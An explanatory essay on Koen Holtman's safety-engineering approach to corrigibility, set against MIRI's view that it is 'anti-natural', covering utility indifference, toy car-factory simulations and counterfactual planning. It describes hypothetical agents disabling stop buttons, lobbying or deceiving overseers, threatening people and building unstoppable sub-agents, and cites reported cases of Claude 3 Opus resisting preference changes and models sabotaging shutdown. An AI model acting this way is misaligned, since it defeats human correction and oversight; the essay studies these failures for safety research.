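# Koen Holtman's case for judging corrigibility by safety-engineering standards

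## Corrigibility and why some researchers think it is hard

An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people stop it or change its goals. Ordinary software is corrigible by default, since a programmer who finds a bug can halt the program and rewrite it. Since 2014 researchers have published a small literature on whether the same would hold for a system that can foresee the halt and act against it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where much of the work began, think the results so far are failures, because they judge that every proposed design breaks down once the agent is powerful enough. Koen Holtman, a systems architect who has done safety engineering for physical machines, sees progress in the same results. He applies the standard of safety engineering, by which a design succeeds if it lowers the risk of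 failure under stated conditions, even though some risk always remains.

### Why a stop button gives an agent a motive

The theoretical work mostly concerns a utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on a fixed scoring rule, its utility function. Suppose the rule awards one point per parcel delivered. The agent expects to deliver 100 parcels in a full day, or 50 if someone presses its stop button at noon, and it puts the chance of a press at one in five. Leaving the button alone is then worth 90 points on average (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50). Disabling the button takes as long as delivering one parcel, so it is worth 99 points, and the agent disables it. The agent needs no desire to survive or dislike of its programmers to do this, because disabling the button raises its expected score. It has the same reason to resist a change of goals, since it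 would deliver fewer parcels if it were switched to counting letters tomorrow.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term to the field. According to the paper, almost any utility function gives an agent an incentive to resist shutdown by default. Getting a simple program to stop at the press of a button is easy, but the problem appears only when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

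The paper rejects two obvious remedies. One is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to listen to people. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent told to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to steer it by voicing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

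The other remedy is to penalize the agent for deception and for tampering with the button. They argued that a penalized agent would look for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of "deception" happens to miss. They also set a standard that matters for Holtman's later work, which is that a system that searches for ways to harm its makers is already a mistake, even if the makers are sure the search will fail. They compared the penalty to a refrigerating element fitted inside a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an agent that never has the incentive to deceive or tamper. A barrier around an agent that does have it would not meet their standard, although much of ordinary safety engineering consists of barriers.

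### The 2015 construction and where it breaks

In general terms, the paper asks a corrigible agent to tolerate or assist correction, to refrain from manipulating its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to keep all this intact in any agent it builds. For the stop button alone, the authors reduced the demand to five requirements on the utility function:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
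2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The task is to combine two utility functions: N, which represents the normal and possibly mistaken goal, and S, which rewards shutting down.

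The plain combination scores the agent by N if nobody presses the button and by S if somebody does. The agent's behavior then depends on how high S is compared with N. If a shutdown is worth 10 points and a normal day is worth 100, the agent will give up some parcels to keep the button unpressed. If a shutdown is worth 1,000, it will give up parcels to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues proved both results, and pointed out that an agent unable to reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers would press it. Setting the two scores equal works in the simplest case, but they don't stay equal. If the agent later wins the lottery, for example, it has a reason to avoid shutdown.

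So the paper adds a compensating term, which the agent receives on top of S when somebody presses the button. For each first action *a* it equals

f(*a*) = E[N | no press, *a*] − E[S | press, *a*]

where E[N | no press, *a*] is the score on N that the agent expects if it takes action *a* and nobody presses. The second part cancels whatever the agent expects to earn by shutting down. The first part pays it what it would have expected had it carried on. Whether or not anyone presses, each action now has the same expected score, namely E[N | no press, *a*]. In the parcel example, leaving the button alone is worth 100 and disabling it 99, and the agent leaves it alone.

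In this kind of design, called indifference, the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the use of its off switch. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (2010), in which Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator and an AI with no stake in whether the explosives go off.

Under this construction, the agent shuts down when told to. Until then, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues N and believes nobody will ever press the button. Unfortunately, both of the construction's failures come from that belief.

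The first concerns the fourth requirement. Suppose the parcel agent is writing software for a fleet of vans, and making the vans obey the stop button would cost it one delivery. With obedient vans it expects 99 points, without them 100, so the vans get no stop function. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the saving and however badly S rates the result. Vans that cannot stop do lower the expected score on S, but the compensating term rises to cover the loss, and the agent comes out ahead even in the case where somebody presses. Armstrong's own version of indifference escapes this particular failure, at the price of an agent that acts on incorrect beliefs and may take bad gambles. (Holtman's later designs make a virtue of one carefully chosen false belief.)

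A coin toss illustrates the other failure. Suppose N gives 10 points for heads and none for tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected score given no press would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if doing so guaranteed heads. This incentive to cause its own shutdown breaks the third requirement. The opposite incentive, to remove anything that would trigger a shutdown after good news, breaks the second.

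"Corrigibility" suggests that the coin problem might be solved if the agent considered what would happen if nobody pressed the button, without treating the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. The paper leaves that to future work. The problem of the vans seems harder because the fourth requirement, that the agent keep its creations stoppable, conflicts with the fifth, that it pursue its normal goal. It is unclear how much of that goal the agent should sacrifice. If it would sacrifice any amount, it could spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Somebody would also have to write S, the shutdown goal, which is difficult because an agent halfway through putting up a building cannot safely drop the controls of every crane the moment the signal arrives.

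The theorems show that one way of combining two utility functions fails to meet some of the five requirements, but they don't prove that meeting all five is impossible. Soares and colleagues also thought it possible that no simple combination of this form would work, and they raised the option of abandoning utility maximisation altogether. They called the field wide open.

### The stronger claim

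In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation from September 2021, Yudkowsky called corrigibility "anti-natural" and said that it runs counter to coherence, a claim the paper had not made. Coherence here means choosing consistently, in a way that lets an agent be described as maximising one utility function. He said it is incredibly hard to exhibit any coherent planner that is willing to let people shut it off and has no incentive to manipulate them into doing so. This is the same dilemma between the second and third requirements, but he presented it as a fact about planning in general.

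Yudkowsky's second argument was about training. If developers taught a young AI that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts and then made it far more capable, he expected its general methods of arithmetic to override the exception. He thought willingness to be corrected, trained into a system too weak to fool anyone, would be a similar exception, and he expected the system's general methods of planning to override it.

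In another exchange, which Holtman quotes, Yudkowsky described corrigibility as moderately strongly contrary to a powerful generator of plans, rather than merely unrelated to it, as one might have hoped. He added that outsiders who publish solutions are offering ideas that MIRI had already considered and dismissed. Holtman, as one of those outsiders, took this personally, though he denied ever having claimed a total solution. He accepted that the usual idea of a coherent utility maximiser contradicts the usual idea of a corrigible agent, but rejected the assumption that any very capable AI must be coherent in this sense. He wrote that humans are not, and that nearly all existing AI systems let people switch them off. His reply is a good answer to a claim about every possible mind, but a weaker one to the argument from training, which concerns what happens to today's well-behaved systems as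 they become more capable.

MIRI researchers restated the position in 2025, in the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one of these texts, reproduced in the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, they keep the word "anti-natural" and explain it without mathematics. They argue that solving hard problems means finding plans nobody anticipated and getting round obstacles, and that the same thinking gets round both technical obstacles and a programmer's safeguards. Trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible is therefore likely to spoil one or both of those qualities.

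A companion text, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, reports that MIRI ran workshops on the stop-button problem with a range of mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. It adds that the workshops did not cover every possibility and that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an earlier draft of the resources gave the technical intuitions from this work as the real reason for MIRI's high confidence. A handful of workshops is decent evidence that no easy fix exists, but much weaker evidence that planning and corrigibility fundamentally conflict. The case for that stronger claim relies on the informal arguments about obstacles and training.

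Tests on existing models have not settled the question either. The 2025 resources present a 2024 experiment, in which Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences modified, as something MIRI's theory had long predicted. A commenter under the post objected that follow-up work found models of about the same ability that did not behave this way, which would be odd if the behaviour came with intelligence. The same commenter cited tests by Palisade Research in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, and an investigation in which the researcher Neel Nanda attributed this mostly to confusion about conflicting instructions. A Palisade employee replied that some models still sabotaged their shutdown after being told explicitly which instruction took priority.

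Not everyone at MIRI regards the goal as hopeless, either. Max Harms, an alignment researcher there, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025 that developers who insist on building such systems should aim only for corrigibility. Almost no empirical work has tested his proposal.

### One word, several properties

Some of the disagreement is about what "corrigible" means. Robert Miles suggested the word in a Facebook thread in May 2014 as a name for an idea MIRI was already discussing. By 2021, Holtman thought its meaning had drifted so far that he was avoiding it in his technical papers. His forum post *Disentangling Corrigibility* (2021) distinguishes the word's different uses.

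In the narrowest sense, a corrigible AI doesn't resist a stop button. In a second sense, it doesn't resist a change to its goals. Both senses come from the 2015 paper and make up the definition at the start of this section. In 2017 Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used the word for something closer to active help, where the AI assists people in working out and correcting what they want. Holtman observed that an agent could do this without being corrigible in the older senses, since it might ask excellent questions about its owners' goals and still refuse every update to its own. For systems that learn from a reward signal, he suggested another meaning, which is people's ability to keep control of the goal that the system's behaviour reveals. Such a system may accept its official goal of collecting reward and still have a strong incentive to tamper with the mechanism that gives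 out the reward.

Holtman also doubted that corrigibility is a yes-or-no property. Researchers can measure how much an agent resists being stopped, and zero resistance is not obviously the safest amount, because an agent that slightly resists an accidental press of its stop button may protect people better than one that stops at any touch. If corrigibility comes in kinds and degrees, "has anyone solved it?" is a poor question. A design can remove the incentive to guard a stop button without addressing manipulation in general, and whether that counts as progress depends on which property the reader means by corrigibility.

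### Holtman and his texts

Holtman describes himself as a computing scientist and systems architect who does self-funded research on AI safety. He takes part in AI standardisation under the company name Holtman Systems Research. His case is spread over several texts, which do different jobs:

- *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) contains his first proofs that an agent can meet a list of corrigibility requirements under stated conditions.
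- *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) works out Armstrong's indifference method in enough detail to implement, and discusses how a proof about a model bears on a real machine.
- *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) presents agents that plan with a world model made wrong on purpose. Holtman recommends it over the 2019 paper as a place to start.
- *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) turns to policy and system design, and tells people outside the field what they can reasonably demand of AI developers.

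In the last of these, Holtman criticises a debate that equates intelligence with reward maximisation and expects machine-learning researchers to lead on everything. He thinks many of the open problems belong to systems engineering. The paper is not an attack on MIRI, though it is easy to misread as one. It contains no mathematics, and it cites the 2015 corrigibility paper only once, in a list of existing work on the design of reward functions, without disputing it.

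Holtman argues with MIRI directly in his forum comments. He wrote there that the 2015 paper "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard". He also recalled that he spent some time around 2019 trying to get Yudkowsky and MIRI to revisit the question and found no interest.

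## Do proofs with stated conditions count as progress?

Holtman's case against the view that corrigibility is "super-hard" starts from a theorem. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) builds a safety layer for a utility maximiser and proves that the agent will accept a change of goal in any universe that meets certain conditions. Most of his critics doubt that the theorem is about corrigibility in a sense that matters and suspect that the conditions leave out the hard part, but they have not challenged the proof itself.

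### A car factory with a button

The running example is a toy universe in which an agent runs a car factory. In each time step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Its normal reward function, N, gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. People come to regret petrol cars, and at the end of the sixth step they press a button that switches the agent to a second reward function, S, which gives −2 for a petrol car and still gives 1 for an electric one. The agent can foresee the button press. If it builds nine petrol cars instead of ten, it can use the spare resources to lobby for an earlier or later press.

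Holtman wrote a simulator that computes the agent's best plan over a factory life of 25 steps. Without the safety layer, the agent lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect. If each act of lobbying delays the button press by 1.5 steps or more, the button is never pressed.

Retuning the rewards can remove the motive. In one setting the agent stops lobbying if an electric car earns exactly 2 points after the press, but at 2.5 points it lobbies for an earlier press, and somebody would have to find the right number before switching the agent on. Holtman takes from Armstrong the idea of letting the agent work out the balance itself when the press comes. Write V(N) for the total that an N-maximiser would expect from that moment on, and V(S) for the total that an S-maximiser would expect, with each step counting for 0.9 of the step before. The layer then pays the agent a one-off compensation of

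V(N) − V(S)

If the factory ran forever, building ten petrol cars a step would be worth 200 points under N, and building ten electric cars a step would be worth 100 points under S. The compensation is therefore 100 points, so the agent gets 200 whether or not anyone presses the button. At every level of lobbying power that Holtman shows, the simulated agent builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the button press and switches to electric cars.

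Holtman's formula resembles the one from 2015, but his term starts from the press and calculates forward. The 2015 term starts from the moment before the press and calculates what the agent would expect given that no press occurs, so information about a coin toss could affect the result. Holtman simulated the coin gamble, with its button-pressing arm. The agent with the 2015 term gambled even at a 30 per cent chance of winning, while his own agent needed at least even odds. His agent would still build the arm at those odds if building it took no resources, so Holtman has to assume that it takes some. In a later forum comment, he attributed the 2015 failure to using a conditional probability where a counterfactual was needed. He no longer fully stood by his 2019 diagnosis, in which he had partly blamed the 2015 model for placing the utility function outside the physical world.

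### What the proofs cover

Holtman lists six properties, five from 2015 and one of his own: the agent must look after the equipment it will need once somebody presses the button. His own layer makes this sixth property necessary, because the agent plans as an N-maximiser until the press and so has no use for the tools that build electric cars. In one simulation, those tools will break at step ten unless the agent gives up one car at step three to save them. The agent keeps the car, and once the tools break, the factory stands idle. To prevent this, Holtman adds a maintenance penalty of 10,000 points in any step where an S-maximiser, put in charge at that moment, could expect fewer than 5 points.

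The theorems establish two of the six properties. After a press, the agent picks exactly the actions an S-maximiser would pick, and before it, exactly those of an N-maximiser with the maintenance penalty added. The other four properties need support from outside the theorems. The agent leaves the button alone only if interfering with it would leave the agent worse off. In the simulator, the agent doesn't interfere when doing so means 1 per cent fewer cars in that step, but it presses or disables the button when doing so means 1 per cent more. Holtman therefore wants to make interference so difficult that it isn't worth the agent's effort. His "button" could be a stream of signed permission messages from a remote operations centre, which people would press by ceasing to send them. To keep going, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key. The new maintenance property holds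 as long as nothing in the universe actively works against it. For the requirement that sub-agents also obey the button, he relies partly on simulations and partly on an informal argument about how he expects advanced agents to behave.

The theorems' main condition is that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact. Holtman illustrates a universe that breaks this condition with the Unstoppable Weasel, which gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring whatever the agent does. No agent is corrigible there. A subtler creature, the Bribal Cat, offers free petrol cars if the agent deletes its compensation term. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a further penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the Cat would have to offer about 5,000 cars. But too large a penalty would make the agent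 devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites and would make it easy to blackmail. The abstract excludes such cases by restricting the result to "non-hostile universes".

Another condition is that nothing in the universe may react to which reward function the agent is running. Holtman couldn't finish the proof without it, so he asked what the agent would do if the condition failed. The agent would build a device that reads its reward function and wrecks electric-car production if it finds a pure S. The real agent runs the combined function, so the wrecking happens only in the imagined future used to calculate V(S). A lower V(S) means a higher compensation, so the agent benefits from damage that never occurs. It even lobbies for an early button press, to get the compensation sooner. Holtman then redesigned the layer so that the proof no longer needs this condition. It is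 hard to see how anyone would have found the fault by arguing about agents in general, and its discovery is the best evidence in the paper that writing conditions down is productive.

### From the model to the machine

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) replaces the button with an input terminal through which people can repeatedly change the reward function. He also argues that a proof about a model implies nothing on its own about a real machine, but that designers can narrow the gap by making the model more realistic or by building the machine and its surroundings to stay close to the model.

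His example of the second approach is a bridge. Engineers simulate the forces on each steel beam and require each force to stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, say 3. The factor covers both things they can measure, such as variation between batches of steel, and things they can't measure well, such as wind that sets the deck swinging. The number 3 comes from a safety culture rather than a theorem. Holtman uses that term for the written and unwritten rules by which a profession decides when a design is safe enough to build.

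The corresponding gap for his agent concerns the computer it runs on. The model places this computer outside the physical world, where nothing can damage it, but in a real factory the agent could send a robot to tamper with it. Holtman sketches a design that puts the computer in a separate building, with five metres of empty space around it, sensors that detect any intruder, and a penalty in the reward function for setting them off. The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain by tampering, so he caps the possible gain. An enormous penalty would be no safer, because the agent would then neglect making cars to guard the building.

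All this assumes that the agent predicts the penalty correctly. Holtman imagines an agent that paints a robot with pink polka dots. It has never seen such a robot trip the sensors, and it wrongly puts the chance of that happening at 0.027 per cent per step. Engineers could estimate the risk of that mistake with simulations. He expects much more trouble from an agent that misjudges a change to its production line and blows up the factory, and he doesn't think future research will make all such risks fully tractable.

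The same paper contains a result that counts against the formal properties. In a second toy world, people sabotage the agent's petrol line if they find that it has ignored their update. The agent with the safety layer never ignores an update, but its compensation depends on an imagined future in which it does and is sabotaged. A later update would postpone that sabotage, so the agent lobbies for one when it has a middling level of lobbying power. It does so even though it is provably indifferent to who controls the input signal. Holtman added a warning to the revised 2019 paper that an agent can meet all six properties and still lobby in this way.

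### The argument over the abstract

The dispute with MIRI's side began in 2021 in the comments under *Disentangling Corrigibility*, where Holtman had linked to the 2019 paper as an example of a design that provably meets more of the 2015 requirements. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't yet looked at the paper, but that the claims in its abstract were "very large" and he would be very surprised if the paper fulfilled them. Holtman reread the abstract and answered that he found the claims neither large nor hard to believe.

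Alex Turner, an alignment researcher known for theorems about when agents seek power, agreed with Yudkowsky about the abstract after reading about six pages of the paper. He thought Holtman had proved that an agent satisfies a formal property and then called the agent corrigible, a word readers take in its ordinary sense. In his own work, Turner writes "POWER" for the quantity in his theorems and "power" for the everyday idea. He said that if "corrigible" had its ordinary meaning, the abstract would mean he could give any goal to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and be sure it would never get in people's way, which he said would be an absolute breakthrough. He added that nobody knows how to reliably identify an event such as "somebody pressed the button" inside an agent's world model, the part that predicts the results of its actions.

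Holtman's long reply accused both men of reading with utopian expectations. He wrote that mathematicians routinely use a word both informally and for a defined property, and that much of the 35-page paper is about boundary conditions. If Turner wanted a method that reduces the risk to zero under all circumstances, Holtman said, neither Holtman himself nor anyone else had one. He offered techniques that leave a low but non-zero residual risk when engineers wrap them around a well-tested system. He later argued that if corrigibility is defined to require 100 per cent safety, it is trivial to prove that no provably corrigible AI can exist, because fallible humans have to build it and check the proof.

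Turner objected to the wording of the abstract, which describes a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents that "will not resist" correction. He thought this sounded like a claim about deployed machines, and suggested saying that the layer significantly increases the probability that they won't resist. Holtman said that this was what he had meant. Turner was right about the abstract, which lacks that qualification, but the rest of the paper describes the limits at length.

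The argument about world models came down to whether a machine must identify what pressed its stop button. Turner granted that today's systems can recognise a stop signal. But he asked how AIXI, if the switch is just a channel that carries a 0 or a 1, could distinguish worlds in which people press the button from worlds in which a rock falls on it. Holtman replied that it doesn't have to, because any press stops the machine, whatever the reason. He didn't trust a learned classifier to tell humans from rocks in every future emergency, and he preferred the occasional inconvenience of an accidental stop.

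This is a sound engineering choice. The agent no longer needs to understand what a press is, but the button still needs protection. Holtman pointed out in 2020 that the proven indifference covers only the digital signal inside the computer, not the physical terminal, which an agent might take apart for spare parts. Suppressing that motive takes further measures in the physical world, and any rule against damaging the terminal has to identify the terminal, so a smaller version of Turner's problem returns. The full problem would return for systems that rebuild their own reasoning from the ground up, and Holtman advised against building those. He and Turner also disagreed about whether anyone could safely test a very capable system, a question that belongs with Holtman's proposals for layered safeguards.

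### Which machine would the agent build?

A more technical criticism came in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), a forum post by John Wentworth under the name johnswentworth. The post was an attempt to get past the obstacles MIRI had met, including the requirement that an agent's creations also respond to the shutdown button. A commenter suggested that Holtman's correction terms would already handle the scenario. The reply, written after about an hour with the 2019 paper, was that the design basically doesn't work.

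The critic thought the formalism worse than MIRI's because its many time steps require every proof to use recursive definitions, which makes problems easier to miss, without adding any helpful mechanism. The critic also objected that it assumes the agent observes the whole state of the world at every step. This second objection is fair for the 2019 theorems, but the 2020 paper partly addresses it with a learning agent that has limited sensors and finite memory, and is indifferent to the input signal from the moment somebody switches it on.

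The other commenter defended Holtman's work as rigorous and, because of the simulator, testable, and challenged the critic to produce a concrete failure. The critic offered one in which the agent chooses once, at the start, between two machines. One builds a petrol car every step forever, and the other does the same until somebody presses the button, then switches to electric cars. The critic claimed that an agent with only the compensation term would prefer the machine that ignores the button.

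Holtman's reward functions support this. If we again assume that the factory never closes, one point at every step is worth 10. When the button is pressed, the sums are as follows.

| | Machine that ignores the button | Machine that obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| V(N), future output scored by N | 20 | 10 |
| V(S), future output scored by S | −20 | 10 |
| Compensation, V(N) − V(S) | 40 | 0 |
| Total the agent receives (V(S) plus compensation) | 20 | 10 |

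The unstoppable machine does 20 points of damage under S, and the compensation covers all of it. If the button is pressed after six steps, the unstoppable machine is worth 20 points to the agent, counted from the start, and the obedient one is worth about 14.7. Soares and colleagues proved that their own construction fails in the same way.

Holtman had simulated a similar choice and found the agent indifferent. In his version, the second machine stops only when the main agent tells it to. An N-maximiser would never give that order, so it loses nothing if the machine is obedient. The critic's machine instead watches the button directly. The 2019 paper includes a relevant warning that the agent does not quite believe that nobody will press the button, and that its accurate predictions of the press can affect its choices in corner cases.

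The critic expected the objection to extend to the full design, which includes the maintenance penalty, but was less confident of that. On Holtman's numbers it does not extend, because the full agent builds the obedient machine. With the unstoppable machine running, an S-maximiser could expect only −20 points, far below the threshold of 5, so the agent would receive the penalty of 10,000 at every step forever. With the obedient machine, it receives the penalty only for the few steps before the button press. Holtman's own simulation of the full design gives the same result.

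The problem returns if the new machine builds only petrol engines. S counts finished cars, so an unstoppable engine plant doesn't trigger the penalty, and Holtman concedes that none of his agents has a built-in reason to give the plant a stop function. He expects that an advanced agent, unsure which sub-goals it will pursue next, would want machines it can stop and redirect, and he assumes that this is enough. A year later he called the mathematics of safe sub-agents still largely open, and noted that building an unstoppable sub-agent is a winning move in some competitive situations. So the critic's example fails against the full design, but the critic is right about the broader point that Holtman hasn't shown the agent's creations will be stoppable.

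Holtman's general answer to attacks of this kind is that anyone can invent an environment that breaks a scheme and then conclude that the "real" problem remains unsolved. This answer is reasonable against the Weasel, but it is less persuasive when the environment is a factory that can order a second production line.

### What a checker can and cannot decide

Holtman has written that he considers the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved, but later theorists have not taken that as their starting point. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a new construction, arguing that the existing literature lacks goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Holtman's layer does reduce performance. In one simulation, the agent stops production at step six to expand a petrol line it will never use.

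Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University also presents his design as the first complete formal solution, for a class of games about an off switch. His workshop paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, gives the agent five separate scores: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi sets the weights so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the first four. Keeping sub-agents stoppable is the weak point of Holtman's proof. Nayebi handles it by stipulating that the action that creates a sub-agent copies all five scores into it.

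Nayebi then considers what anyone can verify about an agent that an attacker may have rewritten. He proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, and no program can do that. However, a randomised procedure can efficiently check for violations within a fixed number of steps, with a small chance of error.

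The impossibility result supports Holtman's remark that nobody can deliver a perfect guarantee, at least where the guarantee has to cover every agent. It supports the pessimists less than it may seem to, because it leaves room for a proof about a particular design, just as programmers routinely prove that particular programs halt. It also doesn't establish Yudkowsky's claim that good planning works against corrigibility. It does weaken any hope of inspecting an unknown system and declaring it permanently safe.

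The bounded result is the kind of progress Holtman has in mind, a definite assurance under a stated condition. Nayebi similarly concludes that overseers should accept statistical guarantees and rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. But a certificate for a thousand steps doesn't cover the step after that, and MIRI's argument is about systems that behave well until they are capable enough to misbehave. The procedure also needs a complete description of the environment, which nobody has for a real factory. An engineer would have to allow for the gap between the description and the real factory with something like the bridge builder's safety factor of 3.

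## Can an AI plan as if its off switch did not exist?

Several odd failures in Holtman's simulations came from the imagined futures that his safety layer uses to calculate the agent's compensation. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) drops this compensation. Its agent chooses actions using a world model that is wrong only about the off switch, then takes those actions in the real world. Holtman calls this agent a counterfactual planner, and in his later paper on cognitive architectures he calls the faulty model a specifically incorrect world model.

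### Two models of one machine

In a November 2021 comment on the published discussion on AGI interventions, Yudkowsky asked Holtman which coherence constraint he wanted to violate and what he would gain by violating it. Holtman answered with two models. In the correct model, Mc, the machine's software obeys its stop button, so the machine does nothing in any time step after the signal arrives. In the incorrect model, Mi, the world, the people and the button are the same, but the software ignores the signal and keeps maximising utility. At each step, the agent works out which action would score best if Mi were true and takes that action in the real world, where Mc is true. If somebody presses the button, the software stops the machine, even though Mi predicts that it will keep running.

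Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for up to 10 steps. There is a 50 per cent chance that somebody stops it after step 3, but it can give up 1 point to disable its off switch.

| | Value under Mc | Value under Mi |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

An agent that plans with Mc disables the button, but one that plans with Mi leaves it alone, because disabling it loses the agent a point and, by Mi's predictions, gains it nothing.

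The same indifference also gives the agent no reason to protect the button. Suppose the button's wiring is working loose, and repairing it would lower the agent's score under Mi from 10 to 9.5. The agent would let the button fail. If the button's parts were worth half a point as scrap, it would take the button apart. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that an AI which treats a press as impossible will tend to design the useless button out of itself. Holtman lists the indifference as an unwanted side effect and addresses it by arranging the agent's surroundings. For an agent that makes paperclips, Holtman proposes putting the control terminal far from the factory and keeping a cheaper supply of scrap metal nearby.

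Yudkowsky's other example of a failed indifference scheme was an AI that gambles on its own shutdown, much like the 2015 agent with the coin and the button-pressing arm. Mi avoids this because a press in Mi is an ordinary event that doesn't affect what the agent does next. Building an arm that presses the button on tails would therefore waste materials and leave the chance of heads at one half.

A similar change to the model protects updates to the agent's goal. In Holtman's example, people can send a new reward function through a terminal, and the agent can either make ten paperclips in a step or spend the step typing in a function that awards 10^10,000 points. An agent with an accurate model would type it in, and would even fight people for the terminal if it had a 1 per cent chance of winning. The counterfactual planner scores every future step by the reward function in force now, so if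 it typed in the new function it would gain nothing and make ten fewer paperclips. Holtman notes that this agent behaves exactly like the one in his 2020 paper. That paper needed dense proofs, but a reader can check the property of the counterfactual planner on a diagram of its planning model, where no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the terminal's future signal to its score. Holtman has written that most model-based reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn a model of the world and plan with it, already approximate this agent.

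### Building a false model by learning from the real world

An AI that learns from experience operates in a world where Mc is true, so it isn't obvious how it would end up with Mi. One way is to train it in a simulation where Mi is true, then switch off learning before release. Holtman thinks many existing systems get their corrigibility this way, but he finds the method unsatisfactory in theory, and it may not work for an AI that has to keep learning.

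Holtman's main proposal is to let the AI learn only about the world outside the computer it runs on. The learned part, which he calls L, takes a state of the surroundings and an action and predicts the next state. Designers put L into a hand-drawn causal diagram that leaves out the arrow from the stop button to the agent's choice of action, so the agent plans as if a press would not affect its later choices. L can still predict that somebody is about to press the button. Designers don't have to inspect or edit L, so it can be an opaque neural network.

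A commenter doubted that anyone could pick out the agent's own computer inside a black-box model. Holtman replied that his design doesn't require this. But L might learn about that computer anyway, for example if the agent reads its own design documents on the internet. L could then predict the robot arms' movements from what the modelled computer would do, ignoring the action it was given, and the agent's planning would again take the stop software into account.

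Holtman rejects such an L as a bad model of the world. Engineers can expose it by setting up a situation, carrying out an action that the agent's software would never choose there, and comparing the result with the prediction. An L that relies only on the modelled computer will usually predict the wrong result. Random exploratory actions during training and a preference for simpler models make such an L less likely.

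This is standard practice in machine learning and generally a good answer, but it is hard to apply to the stop button. A machine that obeys its button never acts after a press, so its own records don't show what its actions would do then. Engineers would have to drive the arms themselves after a press, or rely on L to extrapolate from how the arms worked before it.

### Reasons to interfere that remain

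Holtman claims only to have removed the main direct incentive to resist the button. He distinguishes it from indirect incentives, which arise because the model still contains people who react to what the machine does.

The invented agent shows how much this can matter. Suppose people would pull the plug on a machine that kept running after they pressed its stop button. In Mi the machine always keeps running, so a press after step 3 leads people to pull the plug, and leaving things alone is worth 6.5 again. Disabling the button doesn't help, so the planner no longer has an incentive to cut the wire. But if the agent can give up a point to hide whatever would make people want to press the button, doing so is worth 9, which gives the planner an incentive to deceive its overseers.

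Holtman knows about effects like this, which had already appeared in his 2020 simulations. He describes an agent that considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. Threats work better on people who can't reach the stop button, so the agent first blocks access to it, even though the button does nothing in the agent's own model. If the overseers would always reach the button before the agent could block it, the agent would gain nothing from this plan. In a forum comment on a related design, Holtman wrote that deception can still be part of the best strategy in a deliberately wrong model.

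The 2015 problem of the vans also survives, as Holtman acknowledges.

### Would a more capable system correct the mistake?

In his comment, Yudkowsky returned to the AI taught that 2 + 2 = 5, and put more weight on where the training takes place. Developers can correct an AI only while it is too weak, and its work too harmless, for its mistakes to kill them. Later they would ask it for something like a nanosystem, and a bad answer could kill them before they marked it as bad. He strongly suspects that the trained exception would have failed by then.

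Holtman replied that the error he builds into the AI is narrow, and far less severe than a false belief about arithmetic. Another commenter thought the scheme would work until the AI examined itself. The commenter argued that an AI that couldn't learn from this would hardly be generally capable, and that one that could would remove the device or build a copy with correct beliefs. Holtman agreed that any learning agent could form a model of its own software from the record of its past choices, but said designers can decide not to let the planner use that model. He wrote that no law of nature forces the builder of a useful AGI to include every human cognitive ability.

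The paper answers a similar argument from economics, that a clever enough agent will see that the button can keep it from its reward. According to Holtman, this confuses the imagined agent in the planning model, which has that reward function, with the real machine, which doesn't. Anyone who insists on describing the real machine as a maximiser can give it a reward function that awards 1 point whenever it does what its program selects. The machine is perfectly coherent by that measure, but so is a toaster, which suggests that Yudkowsky means something much stronger by "coherent".

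I think the comparison with 2 + 2 = 5 fails against the design as Holtman specifies it.

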